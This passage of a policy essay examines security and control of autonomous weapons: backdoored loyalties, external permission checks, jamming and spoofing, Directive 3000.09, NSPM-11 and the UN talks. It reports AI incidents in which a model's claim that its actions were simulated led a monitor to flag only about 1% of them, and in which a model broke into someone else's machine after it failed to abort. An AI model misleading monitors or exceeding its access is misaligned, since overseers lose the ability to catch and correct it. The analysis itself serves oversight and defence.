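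The last objection gets weaker as armies automate more of that work. The objection about complexity is also weaker than it looks, since a simple backdoor could be enough. If a fleet would not fire on the insiders' vehicles, it would in effect be on their side during a coup. Davidson and his co-authors recommend independent audits for hidden loyalties and dividing control of military AI among several bodies. Both are worth doing even if a coup is unlikely, because they would also catch a foreign agent at a contractor.

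### A permission check outside the model

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli draws on the 2025 spying campaign to argue more broadly that if an enemy can persuade an AI system to drop its restraint, the system should not decide what it is allowed to do.

His proposal has three parts. A separate mechanism, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI does not control, would decide whether each action is authorised. The weapon would pause for a fixed time before a grave action and abort if no authorisation arrived. What the weapon could do alone would depend on the stakes. For example, it might move or collect sensor data by itself but would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian buildings. At every point the system would act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort.

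The article doesn't test the idea, but Anthropic's incidents provide some evidence for it. One of the company's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions. It flagged only about 1% of what the model did, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50%. So a check outside the model should assess the system's planned actions and ignore its explanation for them.

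The check should also avoid relying on judgement where a simple rule is enough. Anthropic tested the records with another AI-based filter, which blocks dangerous actions before they happen. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5, 55% of those by Opus 4.7 and only 7% of those by an unreleased research model, whose attack looked more like the permitted exercise. Cutting the internet connection would have stopped all three.

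Two incidents also support the abort option. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into someone else's machine. In replays of the other incident, Anthropic offered the research model an approved way to end an impossible task without penalty, and the model took it every time within four steps of losing its target. A weapon that cannot complete its mission should likewise have a way to stop that its designers have tested.

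Oktenli warns that many harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result, but he is less convincing on how to prevent this. A device that checks one action at a time will miss the danger, and none of his three measures clearly fixes it. The device could keep running totals, such as targets attacked, time elapsed and distance from the approved area, and refuse any action that would push a total over its limit. Totals are also simple enough for the kind of formal proof used for DARPA's helicopter.

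### An enemy who profits from inaction

As with lost-link behaviour, a weapon that stops whenever approval is missing gives the enemy a reason to block the approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, concedes that a jammed platform without autonomy "goes inert". The group also warns that AI errors are most dangerous during jamming, because nobody can step in.

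Whether inaction is the right default depends on the stakes. Let *V* be what a correct strike gains compared with doing nothing, *H* the harm of a wrong one, and *w* the chance that the AI has picked the wrong target. Attacking without approval is better than aborting, on average, only if

$$w < \frac{V}{V + H}$$

Suppose a wrong strike beside a village does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Attacking then does more good than harm only if the AI is wrong less than 4.8% of the time. For a warship alone at sea, where the harm and the gain might be about equal, the limit is about 50%. Nobody can measure dead civilians and destroyed rocket launchers in the same units, but the formula shows why one rule for all targets would be a mistake. It also shows why an enemy's gain from inaction is not enough to justify an attack. An enemy who can jam the link may also be able to put out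 decoys, which raise the chance of a wrong strike, *w*, and attacking may then be worse than leaving him a sanctuary.

An enemy can also overwhelm the people who give approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. At that rate, one operator can make 12 decisions a minute. If 30 drones attack a base within a minute and each shot needs the operator's approval, 18 will get through. The group would exempt time-critical defensive systems for this reason and let commanders waive the rule. Oktenli's scale of stakes supports a similar exemption, since shooting down a drone over empty ground endangers few people.

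Every exemption gives the enemy something to imitate, though. If a defensive system is allowed to fire immediately on anything that looks like an incoming missile, the enemy gains by making a friendly aircraft look like one. Five seconds is also very little time to examine a target. An operator may catch an obvious mistake, but after seeing a hundred correct proposals in a row, they will probably approve the next one without much thought.

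Autonomous weapons should default to inaction for grave and irreversible attacks near civilians, and commanders should plan for the strikes this will prevent. They can send a second weapon by another route, use a fibre-optic link or choose artillery instead. When weapons are defending against uncrewed attackers, they should usually default to firing, but only within a narrowly defined area.

### A checking device fed false data

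Moving the permission check outside the AI model protects the check from arguments but not from false information. In the earlier example of a patrol over the wrong water, a checking device that took its position from the spoofed receiver would approve the attack and record that everything was in order. If the device relied on the AI model to identify the target, it would also approve an attack based on the model's mistake.

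| What the device has to know | How it could be false | A better source |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weapon is | Spoofed satellite signals | Motion sensors and cameras, with an allowance for their error |
| What time it is | The same signals, which also carry the time | Its own clock, set before launch |
| What the target is | Anything that misleads the AI model | A different kind of sensor, or a person with a separate source of information |
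| Whether a person approved | A stolen key | Approval by two people with separate keys |

The device can establish the time and the approval fairly well by itself. Position is harder, but the device can refuse when the running error estimate described earlier is too large. The target's identity is the hardest to establish. A small, simple device cannot recognise a frigate without an AI model of its own. This second model would help if it made different mistakes from the first, but if both were trained on the same images, they would probably share many of them.

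Oktenli partly allows for this. His system would hand over control to a person whenever trust in its inputs drops or a proposed action does not match the system's own assessment. But good deception doesn't lower trust. A satellite position that shifts slowly looks normal, and a backdoored model can produce wrong outputs with high confidence.

Handing the decision to a person helps only if that person has information the weapon lacks. An operator who sees only the weapon's video, with the AI's box drawn around the target, is likely to agree with the AI's identification. Before approving an attack near civilians, the operator should have a picture from another aircraft or a report from someone on the ground, and should refuse if neither is available.

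## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the talks at the United Nations

Designers mostly build the safeguards that the rules require. In the United States, the main public rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 version. It is an internal order rather than a law, so the department can rewrite the rules it has to follow. The directive sets conditions for design, testing and approval but does not prohibit any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense at the time.

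### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous because its pilot marks the target.

| Requirement | Autonomous weapons | Semi-autonomous weapons |
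|---|---|---|
| Robustness, anti-tamper measures, cybersecurity and realistic testing | Yes | Yes |
| Ending an attack, or asking the operator, when the weapon cannot stay within its limits | Yes | Yes |
| AI that withstands adversarial attacks and spoofing | If the weapon uses AI | If the weapon uses AI |
| Approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding | Yes, with exceptions | No |

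Most of the exceptions in the last row are for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and deployed drones by attacking equipment rather than people. Non-lethal systems that disable equipment without physical force are also exempt.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. A fibre-optic attack drone that its pilot flies all the way to the target arguably counts as wire-guided, so the directive's anti-tamper rule may not cover it. An unarmed scout drone is clearly excluded, even though an enemy who deceived it could send false targets to the armed drones relying on its reports. Other Pentagon security rules still apply to such equipment.

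### The clauses on interference

The directive requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". Its definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain. But it defines minimising failure more narrowly, as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. The duty therefore plainly covers a hijacked weapon that fires on its owner's troops, but barely covers one that lands intact in enemy territory, because that failure involves no attack.

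The directive's most useful clause for a weapon that has lost contact requires it to complete its attack within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The clause works well against jamming if the weapon can detect that it is no longer within those constraints. It is much weaker against deception, because a weapon given a false position may not detect that it has left its permitted area.

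To guard against takeover, the directive requires "appropriate" anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity, in proportion to the potential consequences of an unintended attack or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Scaling protection to the possible harm is sensible, but the directive does not specify whether to assess the harm from a single drone or from the whole fleet. One small drone can do only limited damage, which would justify light protection, but a fleet that shares a key or a software flaw needs much stronger protection.

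Testers must show, partly through repeated cyber testing, that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Once the weapon is in use, its owner must monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. These are good requirements, given how easily red teams got into earlier American weapons.

Before the military fields a weapon, the senior reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A fast route for corrections would also attract intruders. Signing the software would protect this route, but the directive does not mention signatures.

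### Target selection after the link fails

The original 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no such sentence, so readers now have to infer the limit from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and the rule about ending an attack or asking the operator.

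In the earlier scenario of a munition sent against a rocket launcher beside a village, an operator had to check the live video before the final dive. If the link fails, the munition can't meet that condition or receive further instructions from the operator, so under the directive it has to break off. If the commander had approved the attack without a final check, the munition could continue, because an operator had already selected the launcher as the target.

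Suppose instead that the launcher is gone and the munition starts looking for another one. The directive specifies that a type of target is not a specific target group, so only a weapon approved as autonomous, or covered by an exception, may do this. But the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to attack, so the definition doesn't prevent a fault that makes the software choose new targets when the link fails, contrary to its makers' intention. Testers have to find that fault before launch, and they are more likely to look for it if a rule requires them to.

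Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The safer reading is that they may do so only if they have tracked those tanks continuously, since otherwise the software would be choosing targets that nobody selected.

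Jamming also undermines the exception for supervised defences, which are exempt from the senior review partly because a person can step in. An enemy can prevent that by cutting the supervisor's link. The directive has no specific rule on whether the weapon should then stop firing or continue unsupervised, so designers and commanders need to decide this before deployment.

### What the directive leaves to engineers

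The directive does not specify how a weapon should authenticate an order, whether drones may share keys, how long a weapon should wait for a lost signal or what should restore its permission to attack. For cybersecurity and safety, it refers to other Pentagon instructions and standards. Two companies could submit drones with the same airframe and warhead, one using a single key for the whole fleet and the other a separate key for each drone. Both could argue that their security was "appropriate", and the reviewers would have to know enough to reject the design with the shared key.

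Leaving technical detail out of a directive makes sense because such detail can become outdated. If the 2023 directive had named a signature algorithm, officials might now be rewriting it because of the cryptographic warnings of December 2026. But this does not justify leaving out rules about command, such as whether a weapon that has lost permission to attack may regain it without a person's approval, because those rules need not change when the software does.

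The approval process also has gaps. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new review if its owner expects countermeasures different enough to put the weapon outside its earlier approval. If the enemy changes tactics but nobody modifies the weapon, only the monitoring rule clearly applies. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the design and testing rules remain in force. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces a provision that would require notice of such waivers under federal law.

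Outsiders know little about how reviewers apply the directive. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons go through review.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was meant to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, standard methods for testing military AI, and joint exercises in which government and company red teams would attack AI systems.

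One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. The cut-offs of Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine show why a government would want this. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also clashed in February over several subjects, including the use of the company's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons.

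The word "capability" makes the clause demanding. A contract can forbid a company to switch off its model, but the company still has the capability if the model runs on its own computers or if it alone can sign updates. To remove that capability, the government would have to run the model itself and control the update keys. The maker could then no longer withdraw a model quickly after discovering a backdoor, so the government would need people who could do it at any hour. A contract also does not bind an adversary. The clause protects AI systems, so it does not clearly cover the commercial satellite link that carries orders to them.

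The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The definition does not specify who must have that ability, so a weapon that an intruder can monitor and redirect would also count as controllable. The updated directive would therefore need to connect controllability with authentication.

### The case for fielding weapons faster

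The White House argued that earlier administrations had burdened the armed forces with needless bureaucracy and dependence on single vendors, while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also argued that AI can make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians.

Delay also carries risks. Soldiers waiting for a new weapon have to fight with the old one, which may be less accurate or easier to jam. In Ukraine, where jamming methods change quickly, a drone that waits six months for approval may be obsolete by the time it arrives.

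The senior review probably does not delay most drones. Semi-autonomous weapons and many defensive ones do not need it, so abolishing it would mainly speed up weapons that choose their own targets for attack. Shortening the tests would speed up a wider range of weapons, but the owner needs those tests to learn whether an enemy can take the weapons over.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected a week after the memorandum. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or civilians in an allied country. The ally might then restrict American bases or overflights. He asked Hegseth to answer by 26 June whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, how it was balancing the danger against speed, and whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons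 on their territory.

Gallego's letter contains no evidence that an adversary has tried this, but the idea is plausible. The drones that strayed into Latvia caused a political crisis without hurting anyone. An enemy who wanted American forces out of a country would not need full control of a weapon, because one attack on the wrong village might be enough. Investigators might never establish whether the enemy or a software fault had caused it.

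### The Senate's defence bill

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law, but it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

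The draft would require operators to be able to supervise these weapons and to intervene or end an attack. The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The repository may be the most valuable of these proposals, because designers of one drone could learn from an accident involving another, such as the Fire Scout's. Records of target selection would also help investigators distinguish a false order from a bad identification. But anyone who captured the weapon could learn a good deal from these records about how it chooses targets, so the weapon should encrypt them with a public key, and the private key needed to read them should stay at the base.

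The rules on intervention need more care. A command to stop is useless if the weapon can't receive it, and an enemy can try to use any channel for manual control. A designer could satisfy a bare requirement for manual control by adding a poorly protected radio link, which would make the weapon easier to hijack.

The committee also wanted the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, which could leave it without enough money to meet a legal duty to test thoroughly.

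A law would be harder to undo than a directive, because a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite its own policy in 90 days but cannot order Congress to amend a statute. The committee's draft would not have the force of law until Congress passed it and the president signed it.

### The missing revision and the new command

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Just Security analysis described the update as pending on 24 July, and the latest public text is still the one from January 2023. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, or put the most sensitive parts in the classified annex. Either way, the public has no revised rules on interference or lost contact to compare with the old ones.

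The people who write and apply those rules may also change. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. By the end of December, they intend to talk to Congress about giving it purchasing powers and others like those of a military service. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not legislate.

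Under the 2023 directive, the services and a few other organisations design and test their own weapons, and senior officials outside them approve the most autonomous ones. A command with powers like a service's could take over much of the design and testing. It would have more expertise than scattered programme offices, and it could require one good system of keys. But its mission is to build uncrewed forces quickly, so it would be under pressure to accept weak protection, and the officials who approve its weapons should therefore stay outside it.

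### The guiding principle of 2019

International rules are much less specific. States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorist groups acquiring the weapons.

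The principle is not legally binding, and a state could follow it by considering the danger and doing nothing. It applies when a state develops or acquires a weapon, but many of the problems in Ukraine and the Baltic arose later, from an enemy's countermeasures. Still, it shows that governments agree hacking and spoofing are relevant, which makes the omission of both from a later draft more surprising.

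### The draft elements

A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 writing elements for a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should also test these weapons in realistic simulations and keep them under a responsible chain of command. The draft has no clause on hacking, spoofing, authentication or acquisition by terrorists.

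Some clauses would help indirectly. A state that knows an enemy can easily redirect its weapon will struggle to argue that it can anticipate the weapon's effects. A lawyer could therefore read a duty to resist takeover into the prohibition, but the argument would be weaker against a state that had never tested for the flaw than against one that had found it in testing.

Other clauses have loopholes. The draft asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission "without human intervention". This wording would allow a change caused by an enemy's forged order, because the enemy is also human. The clause about the chain of command suggests that the drafters meant an authorised human, and adding the word "authorised" would make that clear.

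The draft also asks that states either be able to deactivate a weapon in time or equip it to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The second option helps when jamming blocks the stop command, but, as described earlier, it can also let interference alone destroy the weapon.

A new draft followed in July 2026. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised the draft's requirements for predictable, reliable weapons and for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". This standard is stronger than the December wording, because a weapon that navigates well in one simulation may fail when the terrain or the jamming changes. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because armed groups and terrorists might acquire or modify them, and to restore a rule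 limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That rule would also reduce the harm from a takeover, if the weapon enforced it in a way that an intruder could not change.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented it the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His summary covered human control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. He did not mention hacking or spoofing, though the report may still address them. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

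### The outcome in November

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a set of rules. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The members agreed to two more years of talks and left open whether the result would be binding.

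Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. Both judgements are reasonable. The members now have a deadline and a text to work from, but Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Russia alone could block a treaty under the consensus rule.

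A narrower agreement on preventing takeover might be easier to reach. Every army wants its weapons to obey only its own commanders, so a rule requiring authenticated orders would barely restrict a military power. States could accept such a rule while still disagreeing about which targets a weapon may choose. But each state also wants to be able to take over or divert its enemies' weapons, and none will readily agree to help those enemies fix the weaknesses that make this possible.

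### Britain's policy and the problem of verification

Britain addresses security in broader terms than the United States does. Its defence ministry's 2022 ethical principles for military AI require systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and call for a robust approach to cybersecurity. They apply to all military AI, including the unarmed systems that Directive 3000.09 excludes. But they are much shorter than the directive and give designers less guidance on how a weapon should fail. They do not set out, for example, what it should do when it loses contact.

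No state appears to have published a way for others to verify that its autonomous weapons comply with such rules. The December draft relies on each state's own legal reviews and investigations, and encourages states to share their practices voluntarily.

Choosing enough weapons to inspect would be the easy part. If 5% of a large fleet ran forbidden software, inspectors who examined 60 drones at random would find at least one offender with probability

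$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

This assumes that an inspector can recognise forbidden software, and that its owner does not replace it before the inspection or reinstall it afterwards. A missile's range is hard to change quickly, but a single setting may determine whether a drone can choose its own targets. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but have been used with an operator making the final decision. Inspectors who saw only the aircraft could not tell whether its owner would leave that decision to an operator in a war.

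Verifying that a weapon resists takeover would be harder still, because inspectors would need its software, its cryptographic key system and its test results. Close allies, which already share weapons and some secrets, might exchange this information. If Russia and the United States did so, each would learn how to attack the other's weapons.
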